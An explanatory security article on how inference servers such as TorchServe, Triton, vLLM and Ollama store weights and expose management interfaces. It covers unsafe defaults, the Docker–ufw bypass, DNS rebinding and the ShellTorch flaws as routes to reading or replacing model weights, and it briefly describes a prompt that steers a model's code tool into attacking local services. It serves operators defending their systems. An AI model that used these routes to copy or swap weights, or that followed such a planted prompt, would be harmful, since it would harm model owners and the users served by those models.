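# Inference server management interfaces as routes to reading or replacing model weights

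## How an inference server stores, loads and manages model weights

An inference server is a program that holds a trained machine-learning model in memory and uses it to answer requests. Most chatbots, speech-recognition services and coding assistants send the user's input over a network to such a server, which runs it through the model and returns the output. The valuable part of the model is its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and knows the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them) can run the model on their own hardware, without the owner's permission, filters or usage limits. A person who can change the weights on someone else's server can also change the answers it gives.

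Many inference servers also have a management interface, a set of network commands to list, load, copy or delete models. It lets operators swap models without logging in to the machine and restarting everything. Four open-source examples are TorchServe, from the PyTorch project; Triton, from the chip maker NVIDIA; vLLM, a community project that began at the University of California, Berkeley; and Ollama, from the company of the same name. In all four, outsiders have had ways to access the weights, through the management commands themselves or through flaws in the code behind them.

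### From the model store to the GPU

Ollama's sample command output uses gemma4, an open model from Google with about 8 billion weights. The model starts as files in the model store, the folder or remote storage from which the server loads its models. On Linux, according to Ollama's *FAQ*, the store is a folder under /usr/share/ollama, and the server runs under its own account, which needs read and write access there. At this stage, that account can read the weights, as can the machine's administrator, any other account that the folder's permissions admit, and anyone who gets hold of a backup or disk snapshot. Because the server's account also has write access, whoever controls it can put different weights in the folder.

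The other servers differ mainly in layout. TorchServe loads archives from a folder that the operator names at startup. Triton reads a repository with a sub-directory for each model. vLLM downloads weights into a directory, which is the Hugging Face cache by default, according to Red Hat's documentation for its packaged version. Hugging Face runs the best-known public model registry, a server where people upload and download models by name.

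When a user requests the model, the server reads the weight files into host memory, the machine's working memory. The operating system keeps programs' memory separate, which limits access at this stage to the serving process, the administrator and, depending on the system's settings, debugging tools running under the server's account. On a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider can in principle read host memory too.

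The server then copies the weights into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. In Ollama's sample, the running gemma4 takes up 6.6 GB, with 5.3 GB in GPU memory and the rest in host memory. Ollama splits a model this way when it doesn't fit on the GPU. The GPU driver also separates programs from each other, but the process that put the weights on the GPU can copy them back at any time.

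Loading a model into memory leaves its weight files on disk. By default, Ollama unloads a model after five minutes without use and loads it again when a request names it. An intruder who can read the model store therefore doesn't need the model to be running, and will probably prefer the disk to memory because the files there use a documented format.

The weights on disk can also differ from those in memory. NVIDIA's *Model Management* explains that once Triton has fully loaded a model, an operator may change or delete nearly everything in that model's directory without affecting the running copy. A tampered file therefore has no effect until the next load, and an unmodified file on disk does not prove that the weights now in the GPU are unmodified.

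How soon a swapped file takes effect depends on which of three control modes the operator picks:

- In NONE mode, Triton ignores changes to the repository while it runs, so a new file waits for a restart.
- In EXPLICIT mode, it waits for a load command.
- In POLL mode, it checks the repository at intervals and swaps in the new model without interrupting service. NVIDIA advises against this mode in production, because Triton may pick up a half-finished change.

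### What encryption on disk protects

TorchServe gives a good worked case. PyTorch's *Management API*, the reference page for that server's commands, describes how to serve a model that sits encrypted in Amazon's S3 storage under a key held by Amazon's key-management service. The operator gives TorchServe a set of Amazon credentials. TorchServe uses them to request the model, S3 checks them, decrypts the file and sends it over. From that point on TorchServe has ordinary, readable weights, and it has to, because the processor can't usefully multiply by numbers that are still scrambled. (Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for large models.)

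An attacker who runs code inside TorchServe can get the model weights, which they could not get from a disk stolen from Amazon's data centre. The credentials for S3, Amazon's storage service, are kept in environment variables, which any code in the process can read. For servers on machines rented from Amazon, PyTorch's instructions attach a read-only role for S3. Amazon's standard read-only policy covers every storage bucket in the account, so the attacker might also be able to read models that this server never loaded.

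Remote code execution means getting a server to run code chosen by an outsider. In a harmless example, a website's calculator passes whatever visitors type straight to the underlying programming language. If a visitor types an instruction to print the server's clock instead of a sum, the server runs it. On an inference server, the outsider's code would have the same access as the serving process, which normally includes both the model store and the weights in memory.

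Some servers divide the work between processes. TorchServe has a front end that takes requests and separate worker processes that hold the models. Code running in the front end can read the stored model files, but it has to get past the operating system's protections to read a worker's memory. Those protections are weak when all the processes run under one account. Confidential computing hardware, which encrypts memory, keeps out the cloud provider and other programs on the machine, but not code inside the serving process.

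### Code and settings inside a model package

Besides weights, a model package often contains settings and sometimes program code. How much of either it contains depends on the file format.

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the riskiest of the common weight formats. Older PyTorch weight files use it. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can include calling a function by name. Someone who alters a pickle file can therefore make it run code on the computer that loads it. Rebuilding objects from a file or message in a way that can run hidden code is called unsafe deserialisation. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only a restricted set of object types, but a program can turn the restriction off, and other software that reads pickle files may not have one.

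Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to store weights without executable code. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format covers only the weights, and a model's download folder may also hold Python files that define an unusual architecture. vLLM has an option to trust such code from Hugging Face, and an operator who turns it on for a stranger's model loses much of the protection that safetensors offers.

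Ollama uses the GGUF format, which packs a model's weights and settings into one file. For gemma4, the settings include the number of attention heads, the maximum input length (131,072 tokens, or word fragments) and the vocabulary. A GGUF file can also hold a chat template, a short script that puts the user's message into the model's input format. A template engine that properly confines the script prevents it from taking over the machine, but the template still determines what text reaches the model.

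In Ollama, a model is a named bundle that can include, besides the main weights, a system message (standing instructions placed before every conversation), a template, sampling parameters and a LoRA adapter. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded on top of the main ones. Somebody could change how a model answers through any of these additions without altering the main weights.

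TorchServe archives are designed partly to deliver code, whereas pickle runs code as a side effect of loading data. An archive's manifest names a "handler", usually Python code that prepares the input, runs the model and formats the output, and TorchServe's workers run this handler. Permission to register an archive is therefore close to permission to run a program on the server. Triton can also load code with a model, because the model's directory can include compiled libraries that implement its backend, the component that performs the calculations.

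Model packages that contain many files also carry a risk of path traversal, in which a crafted file name makes a program read or write outside its intended folder. For example, a file name can begin with "../", which means "one folder up". If a model server uses the file names in a package without checking them, it could overwrite an unrelated file with one from the package.

### The two interfaces

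The inference interface takes input for a loaded model and returns its output, while the management interface changes which models the server has. An organisation might reasonably give thousands of customers access to the inference interface but only two engineers access to the management interface. The servers differ a lot in how easy they make it to separate access in this way.

TorchServe separates management from inference most cleanly. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe REST API*, it runs inference on port 8080 and management on port 8081 (a port is a number that identifies a service at a machine's network address), so a firewall can allow access to one and block the other. Triton accepts management commands over the same two protocols as inference requests. vLLM puts the commands for loading and unloading LoRA adapters under the same /v1 address prefix as ordinary requests. A single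 API key protects that prefix, so if the operator has enabled adapter loading, a customer who has the key for chatting can also use it to change the model.

Ollama separates the inference and management interfaces even less, serving both on one port and loading models as a side effect of inference. An empty inference request that names a model loads it, and the same request with a keep-alive time of zero unloads it. If an operator blocks every management path but leaves the inference path open to outsiders, they can still load and unload models.

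The servers use different words for similar operations. The table gives one name to each, with the servers' own terms in brackets.

| Operation | What it does | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| List | Returns the names of available models | Nothing |
| Describe (show) | Returns one model's status, version or settings | Nothing |
| Load (register) | Brings a model into service from the store or, in TorchServe, from a web address | The server reads them into memory; new weights may take over from old ones |
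| Unload (unregister) | Takes a model out of service and frees memory | They leave memory; the stored file usually stays |
| Create | Builds a named model from an existing one or from files the client sends | The server adds or replaces them |
| Copy | Gives an existing model a second name | They stay on the server |
| Download (pull) | Fetches a model from a registry into the store | The server adds or replaces them |
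| Upload (push) | Sends a model from the store to a registry | A full copy leaves the machine |
| Delete | Removes a model from the store | The server deletes them |
| Set default version | Picks the version that answers when a request names none | Different weights answer; no file changes |

Of the four servers, only Ollama documents a command for sending a model's weights elsewhere. This upload command, which Ollama's reference page describes as publishing a named model, needs little more than the model's name. With the other three servers, an outsider generally has to find a flaw or get code running on the server to read the weights. Replacing weights is easier because each of the four has at least one documented operation that changes which weights produce the answers.

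Listing models is mostly harmless, but it reveals the names that the other commands require. The reply in Ollama's *List models* also includes each model's size, format and digest, a fingerprint computed from the model's contents. An outsider can check the digests against a public registry to see whether the server holds anything rare. An operator who recorded a digest earlier can tell whether the model has since changed.

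Changing a model's default version is an easily overlooked way to replace the weights being served. In TorchServe, an operator can register version 2.0 of a model beside version 1.0 and make 2.0 the default. Customers who don't specify a version then get answers from the new weights. The old archive remains unchanged in the store and would pass any integrity check.

| Server | Maintainer | Typical use | Ports | Main management operations in its documentation |
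|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchServe | PyTorch project, which has stopped active maintenance | Serving PyTorch models of many kinds, such as image classifiers | 8080 inference, 8081 management | List, describe, register, unregister, change the number of workers, set default version, renew access tokens |
| Triton | NVIDIA | Serving models from several frameworks, in data centres and on edge devices | 8000 in the sample command | List, describe, load, unload |
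| vLLM | Community project | Serving large language models to many users at once | 8000 in Red Hat's example | Load and unload LoRA adapters |
| Ollama | Ollama | Running open language models on a personal computer or small server | 11434 for both interfaces | List, show, create, copy, pull, push, delete; load and unload through the inference interface |

PyTorch plans no further security patches for TorchServe, so any flaw that researchers find from now on is likely to stay unfixed in the official releases. The port for Triton is the least certain entry in the table, since it comes from a sample client command in a copy of NVIDIA's introductory page for Triton.

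An operation in the last column may also be disabled on a given machine. TorchServe blocks registering or deleting models after startup unless the operator enables it, according to PyTorch's *Model API Control*. Triton accepts load and unload commands only in EXPLICIT mode and returns an error in its other two modes. vLLM can load an adapter while running only if two separate settings allow it.

### Who can reach the commands

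A management command is dangerous to an operator only if the wrong person can send it. That depends first on the bind address, the network address on which a program listens. A program that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine, while one that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every IPv4 network the machine is on. For example, if someone runs a recipe organiser on a laptop at 127.0.0.1, the laptop's browser can open it but a phone on the same wireless network can't. If the address is changed to 0.0.0.0, the phone and every other device on that network can open it too, unless a firewall blocks them.

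An Ollama server that listens only on 127.0.0.1, its default address, can still be reached from outside through a proxy. Ollama's documentation shows how to put a web server such as Nginx in front of it, and the sample configuration forwards every path. Because the web server runs on the same machine, Ollama accepts the outside requests it forwards, including requests to delete models.

Authentication checks that the sender of a request is someone the operator has approved, usually with a password or a secret key. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* shows a vLLM server answering a chat request that has the right key and rejecting requests with a missing or wrong key, with a different error code for each. A key protects only the paths on which the server checks for it, and vLLM's developers warn that theirs covers four address prefixes and leaves many other sensitive commands on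 the same server unprotected.

An outsider can sometimes get around both barriers with server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means making a server fetch an address of the outsider's choosing. For example, a messaging service might fetch any link a user posts in order to show a preview. If the service runs inside a company's network, a user can post the address of the office printer's status page, which can't be opened from outside, and read the page in the preview. The printer accepts the request because it comes from inside the network. An inference server that loads models from web addresses makes the same kind of request as part of its normal work, and a management interface that listens only on 127.0.0.1 accepts requests on much the same basis, because they come from the same machine.

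## Why management interfaces are reachable without a password

Operators usually leave management interfaces open to strangers by accident. Often a developer chose a convenient default, or an operator copied a command from a guide, and nobody then checked whether the server could be reached from another network.

### Programs that listen on every network

If the operator doesn't name a bind address, the program uses a default. A default of 127.0.0.1 blocks connections from outsiders, but it also blocks new users on other machines, who may conclude that the program is broken. A default of 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from any machine that can reach the server. Developers of data-centre software tend to choose 0.0.0.0 because their users are nearly always on other machines. TorchServe's management port listened on 0.0.0.0 by default until a later fix.

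Triton also appears to listen on all network interfaces by default, at least for gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call each other. NVIDIA's *HTTP/REST and GRPC Protocol*, from an older release, shows the startup log of a server whose operator has restricted HTTP to the machine's own IPv6 loopback address. In the same log, Triton starts gRPC on 0.0.0.0, which means every IPv4 address the machine has. Because gRPC accepts the same management commands as HTTP, restricting HTTP alone leaves those commands available over gRPC.

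vLLM's *Security* guide doesn't give a default address for the HTTP server. vLLM has listened on every network interface when the operator leaves the host setting empty, but anyone who depends on this should check the listening ports of their own version. According to the guide, vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed-computing library to coordinate its processes, even on a single machine, and that library can open its own port on every network interface. An operator who sets the HTTP address correctly can therefore still have another port open to the network.

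### How a container opens the port

Many operators run inference servers in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and usually give it a private network. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers.

Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself. A program that listens only there can't receive requests from outside the container, even from the host machine. People who build containers for servers therefore normally set the program to listen on 0.0.0.0. This is fairly harmless by itself, because Docker blocks outside access to any port the operator hasn't "published".

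When an operator publishes a port, Docker passes traffic from a port on the host machine to a port in the container. The operator gives the two port numbers in an option to the run command, and can put a host address in front of them. If that address is 127.0.0.1, only the host machine can connect, but if the operator gives no address, Docker publishes the port on every address the host has. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* describes this as "insecure by default" and warns that it can make the port available to the outside world.

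Ollama's official Docker commands for Nvidia, AMD and CPU-only machines all publish the port without specifying a host address. As a result, the container accepts connections from other machines, while a direct installation accepts only local ones by default. The container must also override Ollama's usual 127.0.0.1 setting, or the published port wouldn't work.

Adding the loopback address to the command closes the port to other machines. In Docker releases before 28.0.0, however, machines on the same network segment, such as those plugged into the same switch, could still reach it.

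NVIDIA's quick start for Triton instead uses host networking. The container shares the host's network, so Triton's bind address determines who can connect. In a copy of NVIDIA's introductory page for release 26.04, the quick start command also puts Triton in EXPLICIT mode, so a newcomer who pastes it turns on run-time loading and unloading of models, which is off by default.

### Why a ufw rule doesn't block a published port

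A careful operator might expect a firewall to catch the mistake. On Debian and Ubuntu the usual choice is ufw, short for Uncomplicated Firewall, which manages the rules that Linux applies to network traffic. Suppose the operator tells ufw to refuse everything except remote logins, then starts Ollama with the official Docker command. A request from the internet to port 11434 still gets through:

1. The request arrives at the host machine, addressed to port 11434 on the host.
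2. A rule that Docker added rewrites the destination to the container's private address. This happens before Linux decides where the request should go.
3. Linux now sees a request for a different address, so it forwards it to the container. It doesn't treat it as a request for a program on the host.
4. The operator's ufw rule covers only requests for programs on the host, so Linux never applies it to this one.

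Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* says that Docker and ufw are incompatible in this respect. The operator gets no warning, and ufw's rule list still shows the port as blocked.

The problem arises only when Docker forwards traffic to private container networks. Docker creates no forwarding rules for host networking, so a ufw rule should work normally on a Triton server started with NVIDIA's quick start, which uses host networking. A firewall outside the machine, such as a cloud provider's, also works because it can drop the request before Docker's rule rewrites it.

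### Servers designed for a trusted network

An open port would matter less if the server required a login, but many servers don't, often because their developers expected other software to authenticate users.

NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* describes Triton as mainly a microservice, a component that other programs in a larger system call. Users of such a system connect to a gateway, which checks their identity and passes approved requests to the components behind it, so a password check at each component would add work for little benefit. But when someone starts Triton alone on a rented machine, no gateway checks who is connecting.

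Triton Inference Server requires a shared secret only if the operator turns that feature on. The operator can set one secret for inference and another for loading and unloading models, according to NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs*, an archived page that labels the feature as beta. Triton's command-line reference recommends using it to limit model-control commands to trusted users.

PyTorch's distributed-computing library is designed on the same assumption. According to vLLM's guide, the library accepts connections from anywhere, sends its messages unencrypted and omits authorisation for speed. PyTorch's developers intend this and expect operators to keep the library on an isolated network.

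vLLM has an optional gRPC port with no login or encryption either. It stays off unless the operator asks for it, but it then listens on the same address as the HTTP server. If the HTTP server is open to customers, so is the gRPC port, unless a firewall separates them. Someone who reaches it can run the model, pause it or, where the operator has configured weight updates for training, start one.

A trusted network is also hard to keep secure when the model can run code. vLLM offers a demonstration tool, off by default, that runs model-written Python in a Docker container. The container has no network isolation of its own, so it may be able to reach other services on the host's network. The vLLM project warns that an outsider could use a malicious prompt to steer the model into attacking those services, including PyTorch's unprotected ports. The outsider would need access only to the chat.

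### What vLLM's API key protects

vLLM's API key protects only four address prefixes, which include chat, text completion, embeddings and the list of models. An operator who sets the key could reasonably assume that it protects the whole server, but a stranger without it can still use the model through several other paths. One of them, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's machine-learning service SageMaker, leads to the same inference functions as the protected paths.

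The unprotected paths also include commands to pause the model, cancel other people's requests and change how many processors the server uses. The commands that set up a transfer of new weights and then replace the ones in memory are the most serious for model weights. Developers use these commands in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that repeatedly adjusts a model according to how well its answers score. The training program sends each new set of weights to vLLM, which uses it to generate the next batch of answers.

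vLLM's own documents disagree about when these weight commands are available. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* says that they need development mode, a setting that an operator has to turn on deliberately, and a blog post by vLLM (2026) agrees. The security guide lists the two weight commands among the ordinary operational ones, separately from those that need development mode. It also warns that an attacker could use them to change the model. The two more specific documents are probably right about current versions, but the safe assumption for an operator is that the commands are there until a test shows otherwise.

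If they are right, anyone who wants to update weights over HTTP has to turn on a mode that the security guide says never to use in production. That mode also enables a command that runs arbitrary internal functions of the vLLM engine without requiring the API key.

The key's coverage has changed between versions:

| vLLM version | Path prefixes the key covers |
|---|---|
| 0.20.0 | /v1 |
| 0.26.0 | /v1, /v2 and /inference |
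| Current security guide | /v1, /v2, /inference and /cohere |

vLLM's developers have widened the list as the server has gained new functions, but a list of protected paths has a built-in weakness: anything left off it is open. The same applies to plug-ins, which can add their own commands to the server. If a plug-in puts a command outside the listed prefixes and has no login of its own, anyone who can connect can use it. The opposite design, with a key for everything except a short list of public paths, would leave a forgotten command locked.

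Red Hat's sample command for its packaged vLLM combines several of these problems. It sets an API key and publishes port 8000 without a host address. The key protects the chat path, but every path it doesn't cover is open to any network that can reach the machine. Red Hat cautions that the key is only basic protection.

### Web pages that reach a server on the same machine

A web browser can reach a server on the same machine even if the server listens only on 127.0.0.1. If the user visits a malicious site, the site's script runs in the browser and can try to contact the server.

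Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script from one origin (a combination of protocol, host name and port) can't read replies from another unless the other server permits it. But the policy mainly restricts reading. Browsers still send some kinds of request to other origins, and a command can take effect even if the script can't read the reply.

DNS rebinding gets around the restriction on reading too. It exploits the domain name system, which turns names into network addresses. When the browser first looks up a domain the attacker controls, the attacker's name server returns the address of the attacker's web server, and the browser loads the malicious page from there. When the page's script contacts the same name again, the name server returns 127.0.0.1, the address of the user's own machine. Because the name and port haven't changed, the browser treats that machine as part of the attacker's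 site and lets the script read the replies.

The server can detect a DNS rebinding attack because the browser includes in each request the name it was trying to reach, which in such an attack is the attacker's domain and not "localhost". In 2024 the security company NCC Group reported that Ollama was vulnerable to DNS rebinding, and Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.29. To get past this kind of check, the examples in Ollama's proxy instructions, which cover Nginx and the tunnelling services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, rewrite the name in each request to localhost. This makes remote access work, but the check can then no longer distinguish outside requests from local ones.

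Another route was the address 0.0.0.0. It is meant for programs to listen on, but on macOS and Linux a request sent to it reaches the machine that sent it. In August 2024 the security company Oligo showed that public websites could use this to reach services listening only on loopback, even in browsers that had begun restricting access to private addresses. Oligo called the flaw "0.0.0.0 Day". The page usually couldn't read the reply, so the attack was mainly useful for commands that take effect without the sender needing a reply. Browser makers have since moved to block such requests.

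Users can also remove the browser's protection. By default, Ollama accepts requests from web pages served from the user's own machine, such as a local chat interface. blackMORE Ops' *How to access Ollama from another PC on your local network* tells readers to allow every origin because other devices need it. Ordinary programs on those devices don't need it, since the origin check applies to web pages. With that setting, any site the user visits could send commands to Ollama and read the answers, unless the browser blocks access to local addresses.

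### Defaults in Triton, vLLM and Ollama

The table lists bare programs separately from containers started with a documented command. "Model changes" means loading, replacing or deleting all or part of a model while the server runs.

| Server | Version or date | Who can connect by default | Login | Model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, program | Archived documentation | Every network for gRPC; probably the same for HTTP | None; optional shared secret | Off |
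| Triton, NVIDIA's container with the quick-start command | 26.04 | Same as the program, because the container shares the host's network | None | On |
| vLLM, program | Current security guide | Not stated; every network in practice | None; optional key for four prefixes | Adapter loading off; documents conflict on weight updates |
| vLLM, Red Hat's container with the sample command | 3.5.0, early access | Every network the host is on | Key for the four prefixes or fewer | Same as the program |
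| Ollama, program | 2026 documentation | Only the same machine | None | On |
| Ollama, official container with the documented command | 2026 documentation | Every network the host is on | None | On |

The entries for Triton as a bare program are the least certain because they come from older pages, and NVIDIA may have changed the defaults. In every row, "every network" means every network that can reach the machine. A home router or company firewall often blocks connections from the internet, but a rented server with a public address may have no such protection.

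### Who is responsible for an open server

Developers of inference servers mostly leave control of network access to the operator. NVIDIA says that whoever builds and deploys a Triton-based system is responsible for its security, and advises them to have security experts review it. vLLM's developers recommend a proxy that lets through only the commands customers need. This position is reasonable because the developer of a general-purpose server can't know whether it will run on a laptop, in a locked-down research cluster or behind a company's existing login system, and a built-in login might duplicate or conflict with the controls already in place.

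Convenience is another reason for tools like Ollama to work without a password. Ollama notes that many code editor plug-ins use its local server. If the server required a key, users would have to create one and copy it into each plug-in, even though only their own machine can reach the server. Someone trying a model for the first time might give up.

Security researchers reply that people keep the default settings. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, the security company Intruder reported scanning about a million exposed services and finding that operators had deployed many of them exactly as supplied, with no login. Its researchers checked the source code and found that many of the projects leave authentication off by default. They also found passwords written into setup examples, so everyone who copies an example uses the same password. Intruder sells tools for finding exposed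 systems, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but anyone can check its claim about the defaults in open-source code. It also accepts that vendors aren't solely to blame, and points to the pressure on businesses to adopt AI quickly.

Participants in a GitHub discussion of Docker's ufw problem had a similar argument. One pointed out that the project's security document already explained the behaviour. Another replied that a mistake this easy to make is a serious security risk in itself. Docker later moved some way towards the second view, though on a related problem. With version 28, Docker (2025) began blocking access from the local network to ports that operators had never published, which it described as a shift away from relying on users to configure their own firewalls. Ports that operators do publish work as before, so the Ollama command still opens port 11434 to every network.

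Ollama is a good test of both positions because it does not accept outside connections by default. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* concludes from this that user misconfiguration, not a software flaw, caused the exposure. That is right about the bare program, where someone had to change a setting or put a proxy in front of it before outsiders could connect.

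Ollama's *FAQ* explains how to set environment variables, the named settings that control the server. Its worked example for both macOS and Linux makes Ollama listen on 0.0.0.0, meaning on every network interface, so a reader who only wanted to move the model folder would see the open setting as the example to follow. Neither this example nor the ones for Nginx, ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel warn about the missing login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for developers, tells readers that they must add a login themselves.

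Other guides repeat the setting. NCI Frederick's *Using Ollama as an LLM endpoint on FRCE*, written for a cancer research centre's computing cluster, includes a script that starts Ollama on 0.0.0.0 so that researchers can connect to the model from another machine on the cluster. The cluster's network may well be closed to the internet, but other people on the cluster might still be able to send management commands. The blackMORE Ops guide for home users has instructions to allow Ollama through the Windows firewall on private networks only. But in case the firewall prompt doesn't appear, it includes a command that also opens the port on public networks, such as the wireless network in a café.

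Some guides do address the risk. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), from the hosting company centron, warns that changing the address produces "an unauthenticated network API" and explains how to secure it. But Ollama's pages on authentication and network access describe no setting that adds a password to the local server, so an operator who understands the warning still has to install and configure other software before remote access is safe.

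The researchers' claim also needs adjusting, because Ollama's default address is safe and can't be what thousands of operators copied. The container command is a more likely source, since following it exactly leaves a port open with no login. How many of the open servers were set up this way is unknown, because an internet scan can show that a server answers but generally can't show whether the operator used Docker, changed the address or set up a proxy. TechRadar's description of the servers as misconfigured to listen on every interface is therefore partly a guess about the cause.

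Convenience justifies omitting a login on 127.0.0.1, but not on other addresses. Since 2016, Redis, a widely used database, has answered only requests from the same machine if the operator has set neither a password nor a specific address. Everyone else gets an error explaining why. A similar rule in Ollama wouldn't affect laptop users, and it would make the official container command fail until the operator chose a password. It wouldn't protect a server behind a proxy on the same machine, because the proxy's requests would still look local.

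## Registering a model from a web address: TorchServe and the ShellTorch flaws

TorchServe lets an operator add a model to a running server by giving it the model's web address. In 2023 researchers at Oligo Security found that on many installations anyone on the internet could do the same. They reported four flaws in July to Amazon and Meta, which maintained TorchServe, and published them in October under the name ShellTorch. An outsider needed only two of the four to run code on the server, and could then read or replace its models.

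### How TorchServe registers a model

Suppose a tile factory wants to add a model that spots cracked tiles in photographs. An engineer packs the weights and the handler code into one archive, puts it on the company's file server and sends a registration command with the archive's web address to TorchServe's management port. TorchServe then does the following:

1. The front end compares the address with a list of permitted addresses.
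2. It downloads the archive and saves it in the model store. If the engineer gives a file name instead of a web address, it looks for the archive in the model store.
3. It unpacks the archive into a temporary folder.
4. It reads the manifest to find the model's name and handler. The engineer can override both in the command.
5. It starts a worker and tells it where the model's files are and which handler to use.
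6. The worker runs the handler, which loads the weights into memory and waits for photographs.

TorchServe's front end is written mostly in Java and its workers in Python, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe internals*. Unpacking a model archive leaves two copies of the weights on disk, one in the archive in the model store and the other as loose files in the temporary folder. The workers expect to find the loose files there, according to the storage-software company MinIO.

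By default, TorchServe starts no workers when a model is registered, so the model can't answer requests yet. The engineer can ask for workers in the registration command or a later one. Both commands go to the management port, so anyone who can register a model can normally also get its code to run. The handler's set-up code runs when a worker loads the model, before the first photograph arrives.

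According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, running the server in a container doesn't guarantee isolation from the code in an untrusted archive. Checking the Python files isn't enough to show that an archive is safe either. In separate tests, researchers at the security consultancy Kroll hid code in a model's definition file and in its pickled weights, and TorchServe ran both.

TorchServe also accepts workflow archives, which chain several models. The factory might use one model to find the tile in the photograph and another to look for cracks. Each archive includes a plain-text settings file, written in YAML, that lists the models and the order in which data passes through them.

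### The four flaws

Oligo's researchers set up TorchServe by following the official guide and kept the default settings. The management, inference and metrics ports all listened on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network interface, and the management port required no login. PyTorch's documentation gave localhost as the management port's default, and the start-up script in the official Docker image printed 127.0.0.1 regardless of the real address. An operator who checked both could therefore still leave the management port exposed without knowing it.

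TorchServe's list of permitted download addresses, allowed_urls, accepted every web address and every local file unless the operator narrowed it. Anyone who could send a registration command could therefore make the server fetch an address of their choice (server-side request forgery) and save the result in the model store. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-43654. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1 as affected and gives the severity as 10 out of 10 (*CVE-2023-43654*, 2023).

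The setting was also easy to miss because PyTorch's developers documented it among properties that mostly concern performance. It is still listed there, under *Advanced configuration*.

TorchServe had an unsafe deserialisation flaw in its front end, which read workflow settings with the Java library SnakeYAML. A YAML file can name the type of object to build from an entry, and SnakeYAML's standard constructor accepted any Java type, including types that fetch and run code as the program builds them. TorchServe used this constructor instead of SnakeYAML's safe one, which builds only simple values such as text, numbers and lists. The SnakeYAML flaw was already listed as CVE-2022-1471 when Oligo found it in TorchServe. An attacker's code would run in the front end while it was still reading the settings, so no worker had to start.

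TorchServe's archive extraction allowed path traversal, so a crafted archive could write a file anywhere TorchServe's account had write access, for example over a Python file that the server would load later.

### Why an open port and an unrestricted address were enough

To take over a server, an outsider could put an archive on their own web server and send TorchServe a request to register it. TorchServe would download the archive, start a worker and run the code inside, just as it does for the engineer at the tile factory. This doesn't require the YAML parser or the unpacking flaw. It does require both the outsider's request to the management port and the server's download from the outsider's machine, so a firewall that blocks either connection stops this version of the attack.

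Oligo Security describes this as the easier attack, but the first public one also used the YAML flaw. The security company Rapid7 added that attack to Metasploit, its widely used toolkit for testing defences, while Oligo was still withholding technical details at Amazon's and Meta's request.

Kroll's researchers argue that the missing login and the remote code execution are hard to classify as vulnerabilities, because TorchServe's developers intended both. They have a point about the archive, which is meant to carry code. But the design is reasonable only if operators know who can send commands, and TorchServe's documentation misled many of them about that.

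Closing the management port doesn't help if the operator registers a malicious archive. Oligo's researchers uploaded a model containing a malicious YAML file to Hugging Face and found that the site didn't scan the file for security problems. They went no further, to avoid harming the site or its users. Such a file would arrive through the operator's own registration command, which a firewall in front of the port wouldn't normally block.

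### What an intruder could do with the weights

TorchServe's worker processes normally run under the same account as the rest of the server. If an intruder registered just one archive of their own on the tile factory's server, the archive's code could therefore copy the crack-detection model from the model store and send it out over the network.

The attacker's code runs with the privileges of whichever account runs TorchServe. That account may be an administrator's or a very restricted one, so attackers don't always get the "high privileges" that Oligo Security describes. Even a restricted account is usually enough to steal or change weights, because the server has to read and write the same files.

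The intruder's code can also take any cloud credentials in the server's environment variables, unless the operator has used a TorchServe setting to hide those variables from the workers. Kroll's researchers tested the setting with code in a handler and with code in a pickle file, and neither could read the hidden variables. The setting doesn't protect credentials in files that the workers' account can read.

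An outsider may be able to get the weights without running code. The server's reply to a list command includes the address from which TorchServe fetched each model. If the storage at that address is open to the public, the outsider can download the weights.

To replace a model, an intruder can register an altered version and make it the default, or overwrite the archive in the model store and wait for the server to load it again. They can also change the handler and leave the weights alone. An altered handler could report every cracked tile as sound even when the model detected the crack.

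### How the defaults reached Amazon, Google and KServe

Many people run TorchServe without having installed it themselves. Oligo found the same open management port in the machine-learning container images that Amazon and Google publish, and in KServe, a system for serving models on Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. Oligo's list of affected projects also includes Kubeflow and MLflow, which developers use to build and manage machine-learning systems, and AnimatedDrawings, which animates children's drawings. Users of these projects might not have known that TorchServe was there or how it was configured.

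In *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023), Amazon Web Services (AWS) told customers using its PyTorch 1.13.1, 2.0.0 or 2.0.1 images on its rented machines or container services to update any image released before 11 September 2023. It said that customers of its managed service, SageMaker, were not affected. Oligo's list of vulnerable images includes several with SageMaker in the name, but both accounts can be correct because Amazon controls access to the containers in SageMaker. Oligo's announcement acknowledges that Amazon's and Google's managed services have controls that reduce the exposure.

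Amazon replaced its container images on 12 September and published its advisory on 2 October. Google published one a day later. Container images don't update themselves, so a customer whose setup specified a particular older image kept the flaws until someone changed the setup to use an updated one.

Oligo's posts put the number of exposed servers at both "thousands" and "tens of thousands". The figures seem to come from two searches described in the technical post. Oligo searched Censys, a service that continuously scans the internet, for the error message that TorchServe's management port returns to an empty request, and found thousands of servers. Oligo's own scanner found tens of thousands of IP addresses. One server can answer on several addresses, but neither post gives an exact count or explains the gap. The error message shows only that the port answers. Some operators may have restricted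 the addresses from which their servers could download models, which would have blocked the simplest attack.

### Was version 0.8.2 a fix?

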